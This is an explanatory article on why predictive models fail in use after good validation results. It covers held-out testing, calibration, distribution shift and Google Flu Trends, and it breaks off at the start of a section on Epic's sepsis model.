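# Why deployed predictive models fail after good validation results

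## What a validation record measures and what it assumes

A predictive model uses what is known about a case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a patient has an infection, whether a borrower will repay, or what price a house will fetch. Hospitals, banks and retailers use such models daily, normally after someone has tested them on cases whose outcomes are already on file. Some models passed such tests and then gave wrong answers in use. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from search queries, is probably the best known. Others include a sepsis alarm from the medical software company Epic, credit and demand forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the price forecasts behind Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes to resell them.

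Deployed models sometimes fail because the world changed after validation, which is the usual explanation. In other cases, the test didn't measure what its readers thought it did, and the model would have performed worse than they expected even if nothing had changed. Telling these cases apart requires some background on how people build and test models.

### Fitting and testing

Developers start from past cases, each with inputs x (such as age, blood pressure, or the number of searches for "fever") and an outcome y, which is often 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A fitting procedure searches a large set of candidate rules and keeps one whose predictions match the known outcomes well. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by having every candidate shoot once. A poor archer occasionally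 hits the bull's-eye, and if enough poor archers turn up, one almost certainly will. Similarly, when the procedure searches many rules, a poor rule can fit the developers' data by luck.

The effect can be large. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) used data from CRASH-2, a clinical trial in trauma patients, to fit models predicting death within 28 days from four real predictors and ten noise variables. With all 20,207 patients, the model scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they fitted each model to a small sample and scored it on that same sample, the scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

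So developers hold some cases back. If f is the model and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong prediction, the measured error over n held-out cases is

measured error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Users want to know the expected error, which is the average penalty over all the cases that the same source could produce. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify estimating it from the error on the test cases. The test cases must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

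How many is enough has a fairly precise answer. For penalties between 0 and 1, and a model that the developers fixed before looking at the test cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|measured error − expected error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 test cases, the two errors lie within about 4.3 percentage points of each other with probability at least 95%. With 10,000 cases, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points. Both margins require that the model was fixed in advance. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) points out that developers who repeatedly reuse the same test cases and keep the model with the smallest error will get an error estimate that is too low, sometimes substantially.

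The condition about a single distribution causes most of the problems in practice. Call the distribution behind the test cases P and the one the model meets in use Q. The error in use equals the measured error plus a sampling gap and a shift gap. The sampling gap arises because the test had finitely many cases, and the shift gap arises because the expected error under Q may differ from the expected error under P. Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the sampling gap. A million held-out cases would measure the error under P almost exactly but leave the error under Q as uncertain as before. A held-out test therefore supports claims only about data drawn in the same way as the test data. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat extrapolation to differently drawn data as a separate inference that needs its own evidence. They add that nobody can directly test the assumption of independent draws from one distribution.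 Many models do work in new settings because Q is often close to P, but how much trust a run of such successes earns is a philosophical question as well as a statistical one.

### Internal, temporal and external validation

Kinds of validation differ in how far the test cases stand from the cases that went into the model.

Internal validation uses held-out data from the same source. Developers may split the data at random or use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, for example, ten groups, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been the test set. A good result shows that the model has learned patterns that recur in that source, not just chance patterns in the training data, but it rules out few other causes of failure. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two halves of a random split "independent", since both come from one dataset.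 For example, if a hospital's scanner leaves a mark on its images, the mark appears in both halves.

Temporal validation tests a model on data from a later period than the data used to fit it. A good result shows that the model stayed accurate at least until the last date in the test. The place, equipment and staff usually stay the same, and the review *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* classes temporal validation as a weak form of validation. Medical statisticians often count it as external validation, but a separate name is useful because a model can stay accurate for ten years in one hospital and still be inaccurate in another hospital in the same town.

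External validation tests a model at a different site or on an independently collected population. It can rule out that the model depends on peculiarities of the original site. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology found that 81% lost accuracy on external data, nearly a quarter of them by a large margin.

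Even a good external result covers only the places and dates in the test. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, call a single external validation a snapshot. In one of their examples, researchers tested a model of death from COVID-19 in 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. It scored 0.77 overall on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, but the expected range for a new group of patients was 0.63 to 0.87. Even after 24 tests, a hospital adopting the model could not tell whether it would perform well or poorly there. The published record probably also makes models look better than they are, as Collins and colleagues suspect that journals mostly receive the favourable external validations.

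A model's track record is its measured performance so far, in formal validation or in use. For many models, little performance data is collected after launch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

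### AUROC, calibration and positive predictive value

The scale from 0.5 to 1 is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which medical papers also call the c-statistic. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to a randomly chosen case without it. AUROC measures only ranking, so halving every probability the model produced would not change it.

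Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. Of the patients a model assigns a 10% risk, about 10% should have the outcome, and likewise for every other predicted risk. A perfectly calibrated model f satisfies E[Y | f(X) = α] = α for every probability α that it produces.

A model can keep its discrimination while losing its calibration. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died, against an average prediction of 5.6%. By the end, mortality had fallen to 2.8% while the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed that the model had come to overstate the risk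 of death almost threefold.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, and it is what a nurse or loan officer actually experiences. To issue alerts, users pick a threshold and flag every case that scores above it. Sensitivity is then the share of cases with the outcome that get a flag, and specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that do not. Writing π for prevalence, the share of all cases that have the outcome,

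PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Among 1,000 patients of whom 10% have a disease, a model with sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.9 flags 80 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. 80 of its 170 alerts are correct, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is about 0.47. If the same model is used for 1,000 patients on a ward where 2% have the disease, it flags 16 of the 20 sick patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, and its PPV falls to 16/114, or about 0.14. Staff now find about one alert in seven correct, down from nearly one in two, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

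### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data behind a model and its tests and the data it meets in use. Statisticians sort such differences by writing the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) is the mix of inputs, and P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs. P(y) is the prevalence of the outcome, and P(x|y) is the mix of inputs among cases with the outcome and among cases without it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines the main types of shift by which of these distributions change and which stay the same.

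In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Suppose developers fit a model to general practice patients to predict ten-year risk of heart disease from age and diabetic status. A diabetes clinic has a much higher proportion of diabetic patients, but patients of the same age and diabetic status may well face the same risk in both places.

In prevalence shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. Dolin and colleagues give the example of influenza in winter, when more of the people in the waiting room have it but those who have it look the same as at other times of year. Other authors call this label shift, target shift or prior probability shift.

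In concept shift, the probability of the outcome changes for the same inputs. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) mentions statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, which worsened the calibration of heart disease models. If a model has no input for statin use, it now assigns too high a risk to a patient with the same age and blood pressure as before.

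Prevalence shift also changes P(y|x). By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome for any given x are multiplied by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. If prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, a patient whose correct risk was 30% now has a risk of about 7% with the same symptoms. The term concept shift is therefore best kept for changes in P(y|x) that prevalence alone cannot explain, where P(x|y) has changed as well. If only prevalence has changed, a simple adjustment of the probabilities is enough to repair the model.

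Different types of shift also affect a model's track record in different ways. Van Amsterdam (2024) proved two of the entries below in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. AUROC stays the same under prevalence shift, and a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated under covariate shift as long as the new cases fall within the range of the old ones.

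| Shift | Changes | Stays the same | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(x) | P(y\|x) | May rise or fall | Stays perfect if it was perfect |
| Prevalence | P(y) | P(x\|y) | Unchanged | Generally breaks |
| Concept | P(y\|x) and P(x\|y) | No guarantee | May rise or fall | Generally breaks |

AUROC compares cases that have the outcome with cases that lack it, so it depends only on P(x|y). Calibration compares predictions with P(y|x). Van Amsterdam argues that diagnostic models tend to face prevalence shift, because diseases cause symptoms, and that prognostic models tend to face covariate shift, because present characteristics cause later events. If so, AUROC should vary more for prognostic models when researchers test them elsewhere. In 1,170 external validations of heart-disease models, the relative change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models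 as for diagnostic ones, though only 16 of those validations were of diagnostic models.

Systematic reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which doctors call the spectrum effect, so the worked example above simplifies by holding both fixed. AUROC can also drop without any fault in the model if the new patients are more alike, and so harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues report that 104 heart-disease models had a median AUROC of 0.76 in their development data and 0.64 at external validation, and that about a third of the fall came from this similarity. Van Amsterdam notes that when AUROC and calibration both hold steady at a new site, the most likely reason is that the site hardly differs from the old one.

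Outcomes usually arrive late, and until they do, users can see only whether the distribution of inputs, P(x), has changed. Covariate shift changes P(x), but so does prevalence shift, since a ward with more influenza also has more fever. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, shows that under his assumptions the two cannot be separated using the data alone. Statistical tests can therefore detect a shift, but identifying its type requires knowing how the cases arose.

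### Three situations behind a failure

The formulas describe how two distributions differ, but they don't show whether a model was used on the wrong distribution or how that happened. Three situations need to be distinguished here.

The record may have been accurate when the developers compiled it, but conditions changed afterwards, for example because surgery improved or a new disease arrived. This largely explains EuroSCORE's failure, although its predictions were already too high in 2001.

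A model can also fail because it was moved to a new place, even if neither population has changed. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. By the arithmetic above, an alert that doctors can rely on at a cancer centre may be mostly false alarms at a regional hospital. A local test before launch would reveal this problem, but no such test was possible for a pandemic that had not begun.

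In the remaining situation, the validation record overstated performance from the start. A common cause is leakage, where information that would not be available in real use gets into the fitting or the test. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) found surveys reporting such errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. By May 2024, the list on the project's Princeton University website had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Correcting the leakage almost eliminated that advantage.

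Whether a model has moved outside its validated setting or its record was overstated from the start depends on what the developers claimed. If they report that a model finds pneumonia at hospital A, and hospital B then buys it, the model has moved. If they test it only at hospital A but report that it finds pneumonia in general, they have overstated its performance when they publish. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage when the test cases do not come from the population that the claim is about.

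The well-known cases combine these situations, and accounts of them often fail to separate them. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alarm because of spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues attribute these alerts to a change over time, because the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. But Michigan researchers also found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in patients hospitalized in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* combines the two findings, which makes the pandemic appear to explain errors that came before it.

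After a failure, almost anyone can find a reason why it was bound to happen. A warning sign should therefore count only if a dated document or existing data showed it before anyone recognised the failure. Explanations that rest on data from the failure itself do not count. EuroSCORE's overprediction of deaths in 2001 counts because the hospitals had the actual deaths on file. The Michigan records from 2018 and 2019 also count as a sign that the alarm was weak, because anyone with access could have compared its alerts with the diagnoses. They do not count as a sign of the surge in false alerts in April 2020, which had a different cause.

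## Google Flu Trends: search queries as a measure of illness

Google Flu Trends (GFT) has an unusually complete track record. From November 2008 to August 2015, Google published regular estimates of US flu activity. A week or two after each estimate, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the figure Google had tried to estimate, so anyone could compare the two.

The CDC's figure is the percentage of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The figure is delayed because clinics need time to report. Google hoped to remove this delay by using searches, because people who fall ill often search for their symptoms and Google can count searches within a day. GFT estimated the level for the current week, which researchers call nowcasting, rather than forecasting future levels. Searches served as a proxy for doctor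 visits, which are themselves a proxy for infection. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou et al., 2011) points out that ILI does not necessarily correlate with influenza infections.

### How Google built and tested the model

Google's developers began with weekly counts of the 50 million most common search queries in the United States between 2003 and 2008. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week, so that growth in Google's traffic would not look like an epidemic. They called the result a query fraction.

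They then fitted a separate model for each query in each of nine regions, predicting the CDC's percentage from that query alone, which made 450 million models in all. The CDC supplied no figures outside the flu season, so each region had only 128 usable weeks between September 2003 and March 2007, or about four winters. The developers fitted each model on 96 of these weeks and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the CDC's figures in the other 32. (A correlation of 1 means that two series, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Rotating the held-out weeks gave four correlations per region and 36 per query. The developers applied Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which magnifies differences between correlations close to 1, and ranked the queries by the average of their transformed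 correlations.

Next they tried different numbers of top-ranked queries, and 45 gave the best fit on held-out data. Adding up the 45 query fractions produced a single quantity, Q(t), for each region and week t. The final model was

logit(I(t)) = α logit(Q(t)) + ε

where I(t) is the share of doctor visits for ILI, logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and ε is an error term. The developers estimated one coefficient, α, from 1,152 points, which are the 128 weeks in each of the nine regions. Because they had added the fractions together, no query had a weight of its own. Each counted in proportion to how often people typed it.

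The developers ran the final test on 42 weeks between March 2007 and May 2008 that they had not used in any earlier step. The mean correlation with the CDC's figures across the nine regions was 0.97, and the lowest was 0.92. This was temporal validation, and nothing suggests that leakage inflated the result. But the 378 cases (42 weeks in each of nine regions) were not independent, because flu levels are similar from one week to the next and an epidemic usually reaches many regions in the same winter. In effect, the developers had fitted the model to four winters and tested it on a fifth.

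### Errors in use

A new strain of H1N1 influenza (swine flu) spread through the United States in late April 2009, less than six months after the launch. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2013), Olson, Konty and colleagues compared GFT with official surveillance over ten flu seasons. In the spring wave of 2009, the CDC's national figure peaked at 2.7%, while GFT's estimate was 1.5%, low enough to suggest no epidemic. In New York City, ILI accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits in the worst week, but GFT's estimate for New York State was 1.4%.

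Google replaced the model that September. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a paper by Google and CDC staff, reports that the new version used about 160 queries, up from about 40, and that its training data included the first months of the pandemic. The new model followed the autumn wave closely at national level and, by most accounts, did reasonably well for two more winters. In the winter of 2012/13, it estimated a national peak of 10.6% of doctor visits, but the CDC's figure had peaked at 6.1% three weeks earlier. The gap was even larger in the week beginning 13 January 2013, when the model's estimate was 10.56% and the CDC's figure was 4.52%, according to Google's own review, *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues).

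Olson and colleagues summarised the loss of accuracy with R², here the square of the correlation. The first model's national R² was 0.91 over the weeks used for fitting and 0.64 afterwards. The revised model's fell from 0.94 to 0.73. In New York, the first model's R² fell from 0.89 to 0.03.

Even these numbers understate the problem. In the 2012/13 season taken alone, the revised model's national R² was still 0.90. Correlation does not change if every estimate is too high by the same factor or the same amount:

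corr(a + bX, Y) = corr(X, Y) for any b > 0

An estimate that is exactly double the true level every week still has a correlation of 1 with that level. Olson and colleagues found that GFT's estimate rose by 1.91 percentage points for each one-point rise in the CDC's figure. AUROC also fails to detect errors of scale, as the EuroSCORE case showed.

Correlation is also unstable over short periods. For the spring wave of 2009, Olson and colleagues calculated a national R² of 0.91 for the original model, even though it had missed the wave. Cook and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.29 for the same model in roughly the same months. Their period started four weeks earlier and left out two weeks of intense media attention, which probably explains much of the difference. Cook and colleagues still concluded that both models "performed well prior to and during" the pandemic, although the original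 model's typical error tripled.

The errors of 2012/13 had also begun earlier than most people noticed. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, report that GFT's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the first week of 2012, the estimate was about 65% too high. Copeland and colleagues mention the same week as the largest error before 2012/13, but they give the gap as 1.13 percentage points. Flu was mild that winter, so a large proportional error was small in percentage points.

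The review's claim that no earlier error had been larger may not hold for the estimates Google originally published. When Google revised the model in September 2009, it replaced the published history with estimates that the new model produced in hindsight. The original model had been at least 1.2 points too low in the peak week of spring 2009, so the review probably relied on the recalculated history. Someone who downloaded GFT's past estimates in 2010 would have seen a model that tracked the spring wave well, because Google had fitted the revised model to that wave.

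Simple alternatives would have done better than GFT. On weeks outside the fitting period, GFT's mean absolute error was 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a model that used only delayed CDC figures and the time of year. A model that combined these with GFT had an error of 0.232, so the searches evidently contained useful information.

### Why the estimates were wrong

One explanation is that the developers selected queries that matched past flu by coincidence or because they were seasonal. With 50 million candidates and only four winters of data, some queries were bound to fit well for reasons unrelated to illness. "High school basketball" was among the 100 best-scoring queries because the basketball season coincides with the flu season, but the developers used only the top 45, which excluded it. In 2015, Yang, Santillana and Kou used a public Google tool to find the searches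 that best matched CDC data up to March 2009 (*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*). The list included "basketball standings" and "march vacation". When they added data from the pandemic, which had begun outside the usual flu season, the list consisted mostly of flu-related terms.

A query that matched four winters by luck would probably have failed in the fifth, so the correlation of 0.97 in the held-out winter is good evidence against coincidence. It is almost no evidence against seasonality, because a query that rises every winter would have passed the same test. Cook and colleagues' breakdown of the original model suggests that seasonality was the real problem, though searches about basketball had little to do with it. About 48% of the search volume in the model concerned complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis, 16% related diseases such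 as strep throat, 12% antibiotics, and only 8% flu symptoms. All of these had risen and fallen with flu in ordinary winters, but during the pandemic people searched less for complications than the CDC's figures would have implied. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the CDC's data closely, but they had little influence on the total because the model weighted queries by popularity.

This was concept shift, as described in the previous section, because the same volume of searches now corresponded to more illness. Part of the change may have been in the CDC's figures. Cook and colleagues note that in the first weeks of the pandemic people went to the doctor more readily with mild symptoms, which would raise the percentage of visits for flu-like illness without any increase in infections.

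Seasonality cannot explain the 2012/13 error, which was in the opposite direction and came when flu arrived in winter. Giving Google's explanation, Copeland and colleagues argue that heavy news coverage of a severe season led worried but healthy people to search for flu. GFT had a filter for sudden spikes in searching, but its designers had built it for bursts of three to seven days, the usual length of news-driven spikes. In 2012/13 the extra searching lasted the whole season. Google also had direct evidence that publicity affected individual queries, because traffic on one of the model's queries rose immediately when the *New York Times* printed it in 2008.

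Lazer and colleagues consider this explanation weak. GFT's estimates were already far too high in 2011/12, before the surge in coverage, and they had been fairly accurate during the bird flu scare of 2005/06 and the swine flu pandemic, when coverage was at least as heavy. They also point out that Google's chart of news coverage seems to contain no data before 2010. The objection about 2011/12 is good, but the evidence from the earlier scares is less convincing. The 2009 model's training data covered both the bird flu scare and the first months of swine flu, so Google would have ended up with queries that worked well in those periods. Only the autumn of 2009 tested the model on new data, and its estimates were fairly accurate then.

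Lazer and colleagues prefer the explanation that Google had changed its own search service. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, so someone who searched for flu might see a suggestion to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" would return possible diagnoses. Its official blog listed 86 changes to search in June and July 2012 alone. GFT relied on a given level of illness always producing the same share of flu searches, but Google's other engineers were altering that share as they improved the service.

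The timing fits, since the long run of overestimates began in August 2011. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell a cold from flu also rose and fell with GFT's errors. That evidence is only circumstantial and does not distinguish Google's changes from media-driven searching, because healthy people alarmed by the news might well search for the same things. Google never published the full list of queries, so outsiders could not check which ones had drifted.

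Google's review provides some evidence of how much each cause contributed to the error. The model had not changed since 2009, and Copeland and colleagues refitted it on data from 2003 to 2012. For the week of 13 January 2013, the refitted model gave 8.21%, which reduces the error from 6.0 percentage points to 3.7. Roughly two-fifths of the error therefore came from an outdated relationship between searches and illness that refitting could have corrected. The researchers' best alternative, a method called elastic net that assigns each query its own weight, gave 5.82%, but they developed it after seeing the bad season. The error that remained after refitting is compatible with media-driven searching, so both explanations are probably partly right.

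### What was visible beforehand

Several warning signs for the 2009 failure were already public. The developers had reported the basketball query themselves, and anyone could see how few winters their data covered. They also wrote that they could not be certain how people would search during a pandemic, that panic among healthy people might cause exaggerated estimates, and that an event such as the recall of a popular cold remedy could trigger a false alert. The warning about panic fits Google's account of 2012/13 quite well. In spring 2009, though, the estimates were too low rather than exaggerated, because sick people were not making the searches about complications that made up so much of the model.

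On 21 March 2009, about a month before the outbreak, Goel (2009) showed in *The Future is Yesterday* that the two most recent CDC reports predicted the current level of flu slightly better than current searches did. Flu levels change gradually from week to week, so earlier figures are a strong baseline. The developers had not reported a comparison with this baseline, and a correlation of 0.97 is less impressive when last week's figure predicts flu about as well.

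Jurgen Doornik, an economist at Oxford, made a similar comparison in more detail in *Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data* (April 2010). He built a model from past CDC figures and calendar effects such as school holidays, and estimated it on data up to June 2007. He then compared it with GFT in the 2007/08 season, which Google had used for validation. Predicting two weeks ahead, to allow for the CDC's delay, his model had a typical error (root mean squared) of 0.36 percentage points, compared with 0.58 for GFT. He had the advantage of designing his model later. But the result is relevant to whether the world had changed, because GFT was less accurate than a method that used no searches in a season when it achieved a correlation of 0.97 and nothing unusual had yet happened. Doornik also warned that correlation was the wrong measure, and he had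 told Google in the summer of 2009 about GFT's failure in the pandemic.

The validation correctly showed that GFT's estimates rose and fell with the CDC's figures in an ordinary winter. It was easy to misread as evidence that GFT measured the level of flu or would detect a pandemic, neither of which had been tested. The change in search behaviour after 2011 was a separate problem that no test in 2008 could have revealed.

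By the autumn of 2012 there was much more direct evidence, because GFT had overestimated flu for a whole winter and both its estimates and the CDC's figures were available online. In late January 2013, Winstein used only these public data to draw a chart showing a gap of 6.3 points, in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (2013). Google could have drawn the same kind of chart a year earlier, plotting the error as a proportion of the CDC's figure. Cook and colleagues had written in 2011 that Google updated its models every year. But according to Copeland and colleagues, it had not done so after 2009, because the model had performed well in the following seasons. Regular updates might have preserved that performance.

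### The defence and the repairs

*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) argues that critics judged GFT against goals Google had not designed it to meet. Its developers had always described it as a supplement to official surveillance. Critics also compared it with the CDC's final figures, produced after weeks of revisions as late reports arrive. Public health staff making a decision in January have only the first, incomplete release. Measured against the final figures, GFT's mean squared error was on average 2.5 times that of the first release, even without the 2012/13 season, but its estimate was available about a week sooner.

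Their main result is that a weekly correction reduced GFT's mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012/13. Each week they fitted a random forest, a standard machine learning method, to recent values of both GFT and the CDC's figures. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first release, and including them improved forecasts one to four weeks ahead in most regions. The extreme overestimates of 2012/13 could therefore have been avoided with information available at the time.

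Doornik had suggested a simpler correction in 2010. His idea was to take the level from the CDC and only the recent change from Google:

estimate for week t = CDC figure for week t − 2 + (GFT for week t − GFT for week t − 2)

The correction adds the two-week change in GFT's estimate to the CDC's figure from two weeks earlier, so a persistent error in GFT's level mostly cancels out, whatever caused it. In the January 2013 figures that Copeland and colleagues list, the CDC's figure two weeks before the worst week was 4.65% and GFT's estimate was 8.62%. GFT's estimate then rose by 1.94 points to 10.56%. Adding that rise to the CDC's figure gives a corrected estimate of 6.59%, which is about 2 points too high instead of 6. One week later, the same calculation gives 3.63%, against an actual 4.22%.

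In that week, though, it would have been more accurate to ignore Google and repeat the old CDC figure of 4.65%, since the true value was 4.52%. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar rule over GFT's whole history. This rule, the recency heuristic, predicts that this week's percentage will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015 its mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for GFT. With first-release CDC data the errors were 0.27 and 0.42, so accounting for the revisions that Kandula and Shaman raised narrows the difference but does not remove it.

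Katsikopoulos and colleagues conclude that simple rules can be safer when conditions change quickly. Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, agrees that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules, but objects that a simple rule is not necessarily adaptable. The recency rule is simple and uses a new official figure every week. GFT's formula was also simple, with one input variable and one coefficient, but it used no new CDC figures between revisions.

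The later repairs support Castle's view. Santillana (2014) and co-authors proposed a method that selects queries and refits the model each week as new CDC data arrive. Yang and colleagues then developed this approach into ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data). With yₜ as the logit of the CDC's figure and Xᵢ,ₜ as the logarithm of the search frequency for term i, the model is

yₜ = μ + Σⱼ αⱼ yₜ₋ⱼ + Σᵢ βᵢ Xᵢ,ₜ + εₜ

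The first sum covers the past 52 weeks of official figures, and the second covers 100 search terms. Each week, ARGO re-estimates all the coefficients from the latest two years of data. Because 104 weeks of data are too few to estimate more than 150 coefficients reliably, the fitting procedure adds a penalty that sets most of them to zero. On average, only 14 search terms had nonzero coefficients in a given week. A term that stops tracking flu loses its weight as newer data replace the old.

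Yang and colleagues compared each model's typical error (root mean squared) with that of a naive rule that repeats the previous week's CDC figure. In the table, a value of 1 means the model was as accurate as the naive rule, and lower is better. The middle column shows results for a model that uses only the last three CDC figures.

| Period | GFT | Official figures only | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
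| 2009 pandemic | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 2010/11 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 2011/12 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| 2012/13 | 4.45 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| 2013/14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 2014/15 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.44 |

GFT's value for the pandemic makes it look better than it was, because it probably includes estimates made in hindsight. The 2011/12 row confirms that GFT was already doing badly a year before the headlines. ARGO beat the naive rule in every period, despite being far more complicated. Its results barely changed when Yang and colleagues gave it only the unrevised CDC figures available at the time.

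The comparison also suggests that searches were fairly good for telling whether flu was rising, but much worse for telling how much of it there was. A rule that repeats last week's figure is always a week late, and its errors are largest when flu is rising or falling fast. Over the whole period, the correlation between the weekly changes it predicted and the actual changes was 0.44. GFT's was 0.71, even with the bad seasons included, and ARGO's was 0.76. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) reported a compatible result. Adding GFT to a regularly updated model of past flu levels reduced the model's mean absolute error by between 16.0% and 52.7%, depending on the length of the training period.

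Google moved in the same direction, but slowly. In 2013 it adopted elastic net and added a correction for media coverage. The next winter, according to Lazer and colleagues, GFT was too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Its errors were smaller than before but not significantly smaller than those of a model based on old CDC figures. In 2014 Google built CDC data into the model. Members of its Flu Trends team also worked with academic researchers on a further redesign. *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes this redesign, which combined elastic net with a more flexible regression method and past official figures. Google closed the public service the month the paper appeared.

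Even with these repairs, the estimates still depend on Google. Yang and colleagues warn that any abrupt change in the search engine, or in how it displays health information, would make ARGO less accurate until it had adjusted. They also downloaded the same search histories on 25 days in April 2015 and found that the numbers varied between downloads. ARGO's estimates were still more stable than those of the earlier weekly method.

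The repairs also need a steady supply of official data. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance* later applied ARGO to eight Latin American countries, recalibrating it every week against each country's official flu reports. Medical Economics quoted Christian Stefansen of Google as hoping that GFT would help "in areas without traditional monitoring", but an area with no official reports would have no way to correct the estimates or find out that they were wrong.

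## The Epic Sepsis Model: predictions built on clinicians' own actions

Epic's sepsis alarm relied partly on what doctors and nurses did when they thought a patient was ill, which makes its validation results hard to interpret. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and it contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics improve survival, but the symptoms are vague and no single test confirms the diagnosis. Epic's medical record software covers 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), so a model built into it can affect many of them.

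### How Epic built the first version

The first version is a penalised logistic regression, which has the form

logit(p) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

where p is the estimated probability of sepsis and each x is an item from the patient's record. The items include age, earlier diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medications, with antibiotics among the medications. The fitting procedure chooses the weights β to match past cases, and a penalty on large weights reduces the influence of chance patterns. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that Epic pooled its training data from three health care organisations, which it did not name. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 100, and Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between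 5 and 8.

Epic identified past sepsis cases from billing codes and dated each one to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, who later helped test the model, objects to both choices in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals and departments bill differently, and clinicians miss some cases. The dating also affects what the model can learn. A doctor who suspects sepsis might order a test at eleven and antibiotics at noon. If the data put the onset at noon, the test order looks like an early sign of sepsis, although both orders came from the same suspicion.

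In its own validation at three sites, Epic found an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 but gave no overall estimate (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*).

### The Michigan validation and the dispute over definitions

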